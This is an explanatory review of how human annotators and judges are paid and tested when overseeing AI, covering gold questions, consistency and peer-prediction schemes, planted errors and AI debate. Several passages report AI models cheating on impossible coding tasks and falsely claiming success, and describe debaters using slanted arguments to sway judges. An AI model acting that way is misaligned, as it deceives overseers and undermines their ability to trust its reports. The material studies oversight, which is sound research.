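The payment terms are in a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 for each question they completed, whether or not they got it right. The remaining 39 earned the same basic rate plus $15 for each correct answer. These were their average scores:

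| | No accuracy bonus | $15 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer only | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its list of points to check | 72% | 75% |

The second group also became more confident in wrong answers after doing research. Pay varied, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They introduced the bonus for the second wave of recruits and changed the instructions at the same time, for example by letting people stop early if further research seemed pointless. The higher score among people with the list could be due to the bonus, the new instructions or chance. The comparison gives no sign that $15 per answer produced a large improvement, but it is much weaker evidence than the DeepMind experiment.

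The bonus also gave people little reason to do better than the AI. When an AI is usually right, paying for every correct verdict mostly rewards people for agreeing with it. A freelancer who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have collected three-quarters of the maximum bonus. Finding two more of its errors, without rejecting any of its correct answers, would have added only $30.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of 192 online workers that they could earn £6 if an AI became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating the way they questioned a chatbot. The bonus therefore did not reward the workers' own accuracy. Knowing about it had no significant effect on their answers, and nobody earned it. The workers may have had little idea how to meet such an unusual target.

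### Working without seeing the AI's answer

Another ten freelancers researched the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, and two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The group was tiny and not chosen at random, so its average could easily be several points too high or too low.

If the figure is roughly right, the other freelancers wasted a useful second opinion. If people working alone are right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two would agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. Real mistakes probably overlap, because some questions are hard for everyone, so their shared answers would be right less often than that. But a developer could still use disagreements to decide which questions to send to an expert. Once people have seen the AI's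 answer, the developer learns much less from their agreement with it.

A quick guess beforehand doesn't solve the problem, since all 106 freelancers gave one before they saw GPT-4's answer. Reviewers would need to do their research first, which would cost more when the AI could have saved them time. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work in which forcing people to think before they used an AI's advice reduced over-reliance but made them reject more of its correct advice.

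## Paying annotators when few answers can be checked

Recchia and colleagues could pay freelancers $15 per correct answer because they knew the answers to all 48 questions. A company that buys human labels usually doesn't know the answers, but it can still pay bonuses based on how annotators do on a few questions with known answers, whether they answer the same way when asked twice, or how well they agree with each other. Each of these checks can miss a bias that the annotators share.

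### Gold questions

A gold question is a test item with a known answer that a company mixes into an annotator's ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good gold question has an answer few people would dispute and looks like the rest of the work. If the answer is debatable, an apparent mistake may be an honest difference of opinion, and annotators who can spot the gold questions can save their effort for them.

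To find such questions cheaply, the researchers took the pairs of AI answers on which a reward model was most certain which one people would prefer. They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions carried an added instruction saying which answer to select for the bonus. These were the scores on the remaining seven questions:

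| | Got both gold questions right | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Gold questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions seem to have identified careful annotators better, but the evidence is thin because the difference between the two gaps is about a third of a question per person.

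The experiment does not show that the bonus improved anyone's work, because both groups could earn the same bonus and no group worked without one. Careful people would probably have passed the gold questions and done well on the other seven even without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-looking questions influenced people's behavior more, but the gap would also be wider if those questions were just better at identifying people who were already careful.

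Adding more gold questions also only slowly reduces the chance of denying the bonus to an annotator who works as hard as the company wants. In the researchers' mathematical model, this chance falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 to 100 divides it by about 2.4. It would fall exponentially if annotators' effort were fixed, but as the test becomes more precise, they can safely ease off until they are just above the pass mark.

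### Asking the same question twice

Several of the same researchers also studied a check that needs no known answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing annotators some questions twice and paying them according to how often their two answers match.

Researchers were looking for an alternative to expert checks, which are expensive when careful people often disagree. For three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to judge reliably how careful the annotator was. A company that can afford that many expert hours could have the experts do the labelling.

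In their model, an annotator considers a question carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Careful people sometimes change their minds too, so the model lets them guess with a small probability δ. The chance that the two answers match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful gives matching answers 95% of the time, and one who is careful half the time gives them 72.5% of the time. The company can estimate η from the match rate.

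The formula treats carelessness as pure noise. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either will match 100% of the time, and so appear more careful than even the most careful reader. Someone who sincerely holds a misconception will also repeat it. Asking twice reveals only errors that change between the two occasions, so it misses a stable bias. Paying for consistency may even encourage bias, because following a simple rule such as "pick the longer one" is an easy way to be consistent.

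A company can catch annotators who always pick the first answer by swapping the order of the two answers the second time, because these annotators will then contradict themselves every time. Swapping won't catch annotators who always pick the longer answer, since their choice doesn't depend on the order.

Liu and colleagues also compare a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark with a sliding scale, where pay rises steadily with the match rate. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it could observe care directly. Increasing the number of repeated questions from 25 to 100 cuts that shortfall to about two-fifths of its original size under the fixed bonus and to a quarter under the sliding scale. The sliding scale is a more efficient way to motivate care, but it doesn't correct annotators who are careful and still wrong.

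### Paying people to agree

Another option is to pair each annotator with a random peer and pay them when their answers match. If most people are right and their mistakes are unrelated, the truth is the best guess at what a peer will say.

Paying raters to match each other backfires when most of them share a mistake. Suppose 70% of raters favour a confident but wrong answer, and a match pays $1. A rater who also chooses that answer matches a random peer 70% of the time and expects to earn 70 cents, while one who spots the error and says so matches only 30% of the time and expects 30 cents. The same can happen with forecasters who are paid to match each other.

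Simple matching also rewards annotators who read nothing but share a habit, such as always picking the first answer. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that subtracts the matches people would get even on unrelated questions:

pay = matches on the same question − matches between answers to different questions.

The table shows what happens when all annotators behave the same way and see the answers in the same order. It assumes that the better answer comes first half the time, and that the longer answer does too.

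| What everyone does | Matches on the same question | Matches on different questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and is right 75% of the time, with unrelated mistakes | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The correction removes the reward for always picking the first answer. But under it, annotators earn four times as much for picking the longer answer as for reading carefully, because length, like quality, varies from question to question.

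Designers of these schemes often rule out this problem by assuming that raters' mistakes are unrelated, given the true answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) makes this assumption about AI models that judge answers, on the grounds that each model runs separately. But raters who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Two people who have never met can both be impressed by a long answer, and two models trained on similar text can share a misconception. Human annotators who secretly consult the same chatbot will also agree, even when it is wrong.

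More general schemes, known as peer prediction, reward an answer for helping predict what other people will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses this idea to evaluate language models and presents it as resistant to deception. But a common misconception also helps predict the answers of others who hold it, so catching a lone deceiver is easier than catching an error that most participants share.

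### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a scheme that can reward a well-informed minority. It works in four steps:

1. Each rater picks an answer and predicts what share of raters will pick each option.
2. The organiser calculates the actual share for each option and the average prediction, using a geometric mean.
3. Each rater receives an information score, ln(actual share / average predicted share), for the option they picked. The score is positive if the option was more popular than people predicted.
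4. Each rater also receives a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect forecast of the shares and negative otherwise. It is the sum, over all options, of actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share).

Suppose again that 70% of raters choose the wrong answer. They see nothing wrong with it, so they expect 90% of people to agree. The 30% who spot the error realise it is easy to miss and expect 75% to be fooled. The average prediction for the right answer is about 13%, so its actual share of 30% is surprisingly high.

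| | Fooled raters | Raters who spot the error |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | −0.20 | +0.82 |
| Prediction score | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.35 | +0.82 |

The same idea can be used to choose an answer. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a rule that treats the surprisingly popular option as more likely to be true. Unlike a prediction market, the post notes, this rule doesn't require the organisers to learn the truth later.

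The scheme can detect a shared bias only if some people avoid it and know that most others don't. If everyone is fooled, there is no minority to reward. If everyone knows that opinion is split 70–30, they will all predict that split, and both answers will score zero. The scheme can also reward a minority for being wrong. Suppose 70% of people are right and expect 90% to agree with them, while the other 30% believe a false theory that they know most people reject. The numbers are the same as before, but now the false answer gets the high score.

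The "truth" in "Bayesian truth serum" means honesty. Prelec proved that in a very large group with shared background beliefs, people do best by answering honestly if everyone else does. Like an accuracy bonus, the method could sway annotators who know the right answer but prefer to give another, though not those who sincerely mistake length for quality.

### The rising price of checking an AI

A company may struggle to pay annotators for careful review of AI-drafted answers, even if it knows every correct answer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025).

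Suppose the AI is right with probability a, checking an answer costs the annotator c in time and effort, and checking catches a share r of the AI's errors without spoiling any correct answers. The company pays a bonus B for each correct final answer. An annotator who accepts the AI's answer without checking expects to earn aB. One who checks expects

[a + (1 − a)r]B − c.

Checking is worthwhile only if the extra expected bonus, (1 − a)rB, is at least c. So the bonus must be at least

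B = c / ((1 − a)r).

If checking costs 50 cents and catches half of the errors, the bonus must be at least $10 when the AI is right 90% of the time and $100 when it is right 99% of the time. With the $100 bonus, the company spends an average of $99.50 per answer, or $19,900 for each error the annotator catches.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research by their business school, Wharton, notes that a company might rationally choose a less reliable AI to keep people engaged. Some field evidence suggests that better AI makes people less attentive. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, and those with a higher-quality AI put in less effort.

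A less drastic option is to use an AI that makes its mistakes on kinds of answers people can recognise. If an AI that is 99% accurate overall makes all its mistakes on an identifiable tenth of the answers, it is only 90% accurate on that tenth. A $10 bonus on those answers is then enough, and nobody needs to check the rest.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. When pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, including answers to gold questions, the expected cost must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For other rules based only on accuracy, they prove a weaker lower bound on cost that grows with log(1/p). If annotators value every dollar equally, this bound only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

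The proof of the weaker limit assumes that one payment rule must work at every level of AI accuracy. A company that knows the AI's error rate could do better by judging annotators on a long batch of answers. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong and a diligent annotator corrects 50 of them. A single bonus for leaving no more than 75 errors would distinguish annotators who check from those who don't, and it need only slightly exceed the $5,000 cost of checking. But counting the errors requires the right answers to all 10,000 questions. A set of 100 gold questions would contain only one AI mistake on average.

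In March 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors. The company shows the annotator a wrong AI answer on a random share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus only when the annotator corrects one of these planted errors. An annotator who accepts every answer earns no bonus, however accurate the AI is. In the example above, the bonus must be at least c/(ρr), or $20 if 5% of the answers are planted errors. Annotators earn it on 2.5% of answers, so it costs the company an average of 50 cents per answer.

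The scheme depends on several assumptions:

- **Annotators can't recognise planted errors without checking.** If they could, they would have no reason to check anything else. Partial recognition weakens the incentive but does not remove it.
- **The company knows the right answers to the planted tasks.** It can alter a correct AI answer, or reuse a past mistake that a person has already corrected.
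- **People respond to the bonus as the model predicts.** The researchers tested the scheme only on simulated annotators. It achieved the same statistical precision for about 80% less money in an election survey and about 70% less in a protein study. It still did better than the alternatives when the simulated annotators made only 25 to 75% of the predicted effort.
- **Enough effort finds every error.** In the model, an annotator who tries as hard as possible corrects all of the AI's mistakes.

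The last assumption is the hardest to accept. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, a bonus made workers slower but not clearly more accurate. Planted errors can give annotators a reason to look for mistakes, but they don't help those who look and still miss them. And when the company reuses past mistakes, it can use only the ones somebody noticed.

### Errors that reviewers are least likely to notice

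Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so unnoticed mistakes may make up a growing share of those that remain. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI systems that do safety research. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is safe.

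Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers who check catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, or half overall. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones remain. The AI now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers catch only 18% of them. If checking an answer costs 50 cents, the minimum bonus in Bastani and Cachon's problem rises from $10 to about $56. It would have risen to only $20 if the remaining mistakes had been as easy to catch as before.

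So far, this is an argument rather than a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Models can therefore try to look successful when they aren't, but researchers caught these cases. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and they expect this to change as AI systems take on harder work.

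If the argument is right, gold questions from easy tasks will give companies false confidence. In the example, a reviewer tested only on obvious mistakes would score 90% and earn the bonus while missing nine out of ten subtle ones. Liu and colleagues' method makes this more likely because it selects questions with clear answers. Their experiment used two gold questions, both with reward model confidence above 99.99%. A reward model that has learned annotators' biases could also be wrong with high confidence, and the company would then withhold the bonus from the people who resisted the bias.

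A company needs some hard questions with trustworthy answers to tell whether skill on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources for research on this problem, which could also supply gold questions. One is questions that specialists can judge but other people find difficult. The other is finished research projects whose results are too recent for the AI to have learned in training. Both would cost more than letting a reward model choose, and specialists may have blind spots of their own.

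## Paid judges in AI debates

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers so that each can point out subtle errors a reviewer might miss in the other's case. The judge who picks the winner may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Developers can use the judge's verdicts to train the models by rewarding the winner.

An accuracy bonus motivates the judge to be right, and debate gives a model that may know more than the judge a reason to expose the judge's mistakes. The market that halved the curse of knowledge worked similarly.

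### Why the truth should win

Debate rests on the claim that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw and show it to the judge. If the judge sides with the truth 60% of the time, a model that can choose which answer to defend wins 60% of its debates if it defends the true one and 40% if it defends the false one. Training it to win therefore teaches it to be honest, but the same training would teach it to lie if the judge sided with the truth less than half the time.

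When a question is too large for a person to judge even after hearing both sides, the models can hold a recursive debate, in which they split it into simpler questions and argue about those until they reach one a person can answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a version in which training both models to win makes them honest on all but a small fraction of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that makes honesty the best strategy on every question. Under this protocol, an honest debater can always win with a correct claim, whatever its opponent does, and an honest opponent will almost certainly defeat an incorrect claim.

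In this kind of theory, a claim counts as correct if it follows from the answers people would give to the simple questions. The proofs limit how much a model can gain by cheating when it reasons from those answers to a conclusion, but they don't ensure the answers are right. Only experiments can show how well debate works with real judges.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Debate's early successes came in tests where the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge (Michael and colleagues, 2023; Khan and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate can beat consultancy in this setting by bringing out evidence from the passage. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Later tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller advantages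 for debate.

Judges who haven't read a passage have little reason to prefer either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had strong views. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well cloth masks block droplets, then questioned AI models over three rounds and decided again. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

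Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar subjects. Participants first said, for example, whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two statements about American policy on supersonic flight, one of which fitted the false belief. After reading a debate about the two statements, they chose again. These are the shares of correct verdicts before and after each procedure:

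| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, everyone | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

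The difference is clearest among the people who changed their minds in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched after reading a debate, compared with 4 of the 38 (11%) who started with the right one. After consultancy, which uses a single adviser, people who had been right were about as likely to switch (44%) as people who had been wrong (41%).

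Consultancy also made people more confident, much as research that began from GPT-4's answer had done for the freelancers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy slipped. In Rahman and colleagues', consultancy worsened the judges' Brier score from 0.266 to 0.335, where lower is better and reporting 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231.

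Both experiments probably overstate the benefit of debate. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than before, so they didn't know much more, but they may have been harder to mislead.

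Carro and colleagues' headline gain of 16 percentage points came from a group whose initial accuracy was unusually low, at 41.3%. Two other groups that read the same kind of debate before discussing it gained 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 people who judged the question they had just seen debated, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so 10 points is a better estimate of the benefit.

Debate also left much of the original bias in place. The people who began with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate. When Carro and colleagues asked another group a related question instead of the one debated, 58% answered correctly, a result that chance could explain.

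### Slanted arguments

Debaters in these experiments weren't trained to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side argues in a way designed to exploit them. The Brown University researchers had 369 online participants each judge one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. Each model spoke three times. Participants earned $4.50, plus $0.50 if they identified the culprit.

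In most debates, one side used one of four slanted styles, which relied on longer arguments, technical-sounding language, faulty logic or the pull of first impressions. Each style appeared equally often on the true and false sides, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of arguing for the truth.

They fitted the model

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX,

where X is 1 if side A used the slant, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. They then converted β into percentage points by taking half the difference between side A's share of verdicts when it used the slant and its share when side B did. The result was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Moving the slant from one side to the other would therefore change a debater's chance of winning by about 17 points.

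The experiment couldn't show which styles worked. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for longer arguments, but neither the estimates nor the differences between them were statistically significant. Only a fraction of the judges saw each style.

The 8.6-point figure also doesn't describe the average slanted argument. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each debate to six AI models. They kept a slanted debate only if the slant changed at least one model's verdict in its favour and none against it, and otherwise generated a new one. This selection makes the styles look more powerful than they would be in ordinary use, but training a debater to win would also favour whatever had worked on earlier judges. They didn't test whether models would learn these styles by themselves.

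No debate had a slant on both sides, either. If both debaters learned the same trick, its effects might largely cancel out, and the true side would keep whatever advantage it had. Tricks that help the false side more are more dangerous. Faulty logic is a plausible example, because a debater with good evidence needs it less.

In these debates, participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If roughly equal numbers judged each order, as the design intended, overall accuracy was about 52%, hardly better than chance.

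Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between 63% and 41% as a bias towards the first speaker. That may be right, but the experiment used only four stories. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so some of the gap could come from differences between the stories.

Participants who noticed the slant seemed to resist it. Those who correctly named the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they named it after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to find fault with a side they have already rejected. Only about 30% named the slanted side correctly, so a developer couldn't rely on judges to notice the slant.

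### What the judges earned

Liu and colleagues paid every participant for accuracy, so they can't tell what effect the bonus had. Unpaid judges might have been swayed more, or just as much. The experiment shows only that a slant can still sway people who have a financial reason to ignore it.

The pay for accuracy gave judges only a small incentive to reread the debate. A judge who raised their chance of being right from 50% to 60% by rereading would earn an extra 5 cents on average, which equals ten seconds of pay at the study's base rate of 30 cents a minute.

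A larger bonus might help with some styles more than others. Judges who treat a longer argument as a better one may be saving effort, and a larger bonus could lead them to check what the extra words add. But someone who can't tell expertise from jargon won't learn to by rereading. First impressions may also persist despite a larger bonus, since even a month's income had no detectable effect on anchoring in Nairobi. However, the anchor there was an arbitrary number, which is different from an early account of a crime.

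The experiments that favour debate don't fill this gap. In describing compensation, Rahman and colleagues say that the survey they used to find judges paid about $16 an hour, and they mention no reward for correct verdicts. Carro and colleagues paid average rates of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the group. They changed the rates partly to get people to turn up on time for group sessions, and they mention bonuses in some cases but don't link them to accuracy.

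The two groups with the lowest hourly pay in Carro and colleagues' study also improved the least. This is weak evidence that pay mattered, because one of the groups had consultancy instead of debate, and a fixed payment produces a lower hourly rate when sessions run long. A proper test would randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy and, within each group, to a flat fee or a substantial accuracy bonus. It could show whether a bonus still improves accuracy when an opponent is already pointing out errors, or whether it helps more in debate because the opponent gives a careful judge something to find.

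### AI judges and juries

Debate was less reliable when Carro and colleagues replaced human judges with AI models. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Here are the results for judges that the researchers had not instructed to hold a particular belief:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
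| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a persuasive falsehood could make them less accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, AI judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. When it role-played someone with a judge's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%.

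Different judges may not all share a weakness that debaters can exploit. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, a failure they call judge hacking. They suggest that diverse juries may reduce the risk, but warn that a larger jury won't help if its members have the same bias.

Carro and colleagues sorted human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. Majority verdicts were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65%. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy after a debate. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though they made up fewer than 30% of the judges.

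Accuracy differed greatly between juries. With votes weighted by confidence, juries reached the right verdict 86% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the false one. A developer who recruits jurors from people with the same misconception would get the less accurate kind of jury.

In a separate experiment, discussion didn't make human jurors more accurate. Groups of two to four people talked for a few minutes after reading a debate, and their individual accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

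With AI jurors, the effect of discussion depended on who was on the jury. Carro and colleagues instructed some jurors to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a change that chance could explain. Juries of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64%. In the uniform juries, jurors in the minority were more likely to give in when they were right than when they were wrong. In the mixed juries, they were more likely to give in when they were wrong. The researchers also gave the mixed jurors different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

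Using models from different companies may add less diversity than it appears to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested how well nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent votes.

A standard formula for correlated votes shows why adding more models wouldn't solve the problem. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, then n judges are worth

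n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a million judges would be worth less than 2.3.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries on statements chosen in advance. They report that Voudouris and co-authors consider a harder test crucial, in which the debaters can steer the jury towards the claims it judges least accurately. A jury that does well on average may still fail that test.

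### A protocol that allows for human error

Irving proposed a different defence in a May 2025 post for UK AISI. He asked how a debate could reach safe conclusions even if people are systematically wrong about a small share of questions, rather than trying to make judges more accurate.

Irving treats human judgement as a function, H, that takes a question and returns an answer, which may vary from one occasion to the next. He imagines a large procedure that would reach a safe conclusion by asking H a great many questions, provided that H made no systematic errors. Debate avoids the expense of asking them all. Since H does make systematic errors, Irving adds an assumption that there are not too many, even though nobody knows where they are:

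H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up. If ε is 0.01, people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, weighted by frequency.

The debate itself is lopsided. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Alice chooses her argument, which determines the human answers she relies on. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to reject the human answer, under two rules:

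1. When the debate asks the judge a question in Bob's set, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
2. Bob's set can contain at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

These rules protect against false claims that rely on human mistakes. Suppose Alice's statement is false, but people's errors make it look true. If those errors affect no more than ε of the questions, Bob can put those questions in his set and substitute the right answers, and Alice's argument fails. Bob doesn't have to persuade the judge that people are wrong, which would be hard if the judge shares their mistake.

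But Bob can also use the rules against true statements. If there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, he can overrule ten answers. An argument that needs three particular answers fails if he overrules any of them, while an argument with 11 lines of evidence, each sufficient and with no questions in common, survives because he can break at most ten. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that withstands errors on any ε of the questions, so the protocol gives up some true conclusions to avoid false ones.

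A list of every question Bob wants to reject would be too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a question, and he returns to his saved state after each reply so that earlier questions can't influence him. The organisers check that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions by asking him about a random sample from μ. During the debate, Bob can change an answer only if Cliff rejects the question.

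Cliff would have to work out in advance which answers to reject throughout a long argument, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building up Cliff's choices as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to do this when different parts of the argument rely on the same questions. He is also unsure what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited ability, as real models do.

### How much error to allow

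The choice of μ matters as much as the choice of ε. One option is to use the questions people normally face, but models trained to win might lead debates towards strange questions that people rarely consider. People could be right about 99% of ordinary questions and wrong about nearly everything the debaters ask, so Irving warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. The other option is to use the questions trained debaters actually ask. Developers can observe these directly, but they still have to assume that people get most of them right.

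In the slanted detective debates, the evidence in each story stayed the same, but changing the way one side argued changed people's verdicts. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, similarly argued that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A developer who measures people's error rate with neutral wording may therefore underestimate how often they err when a debater chooses the words.

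The computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε without true answers to check people against. Irving offered two approaches. The first is to measure how often ordinary judges disagree with a larger, more expert team, where such a team can supply better answers. If the team reviews judges' answers to 500 questions drawn from μ and finds 15 mistakes, ε should be at least about 3%. This approach requires knowing μ, which Irving concedes is hard, and it misses any errors the experts share.

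The second approach is to raise ε until the protocol starts to obstruct useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much caution a developer can tolerate, not by how often people are wrong. If people are wrong on 3% of questions but useful work stops when ε reaches 2%, the developer would choose a value below 2%, and the protocol would no longer guarantee protection.

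Wei Dai also doubted that many true claims could survive. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program will eventually stop, with the human judge replaced by an oracle that can determine this for any program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions would be relevant to that program, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer without exceeding his limit. Alice would lose unless she could prove the result without the oracle. Wei Dai asked whether Bob sees the question before choosing which answers to reject. In the version with Cliff, he does, because the organisers save the copy after the question is known. Irving replied about how to set ε but did not address this example.

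The same difficulty could arise in AI safety. If only five of 1,000 equally common questions concern whether a particular system is safe, a 1% limit lets Bob overrule all five. The protocol should work better for conclusions that people can reach in many separate ways.

None of the debate experiments measured ε. Judges were wrong about roughly 30 to 50% of the main questions, an error rate that would leave almost no room for a robust argument. But Irving's protocol would ask people only about the small questions at the end of a recursive debate, which they should judge more accurately. Paying for accuracy could complement the protocol by reducing careless mistakes, leaving fewer errors for it to tolerate.

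### When an opponent helps more than a bonus

Debate is most likely to succeed where pay fails when the judge lacks a fact or an argument that an opposing debater can supply. The large bonus gave the Nairobi students a reason to look for a mistake in their answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but it didn't show them how to find one. Many of those who got the puzzle wrong would probably have changed their answer if an opposing debater had shown them the simple check that exposes the mistake.

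For debate to help, the opponent has to know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues report that in the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge must also be able to recognise a flaw when someone points it out. A debater can show that a route through a maze crosses a wall, but it may struggle to show a layperson that an impressive medical term is irrelevant.

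More debate can partly make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models against AI judges, one of which the researchers had deliberately weakened. When the first debater could reply to its critic, training with the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the stronger judge without a reply.

Debate can also change which question the judge has to answer. For example, a protocol could require debaters to present percentages as counts with a diagram, a format that helped students in Nairobi. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. Among their participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who reason well may notice physical evidence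 more, so the checklist itself needs to be tested.

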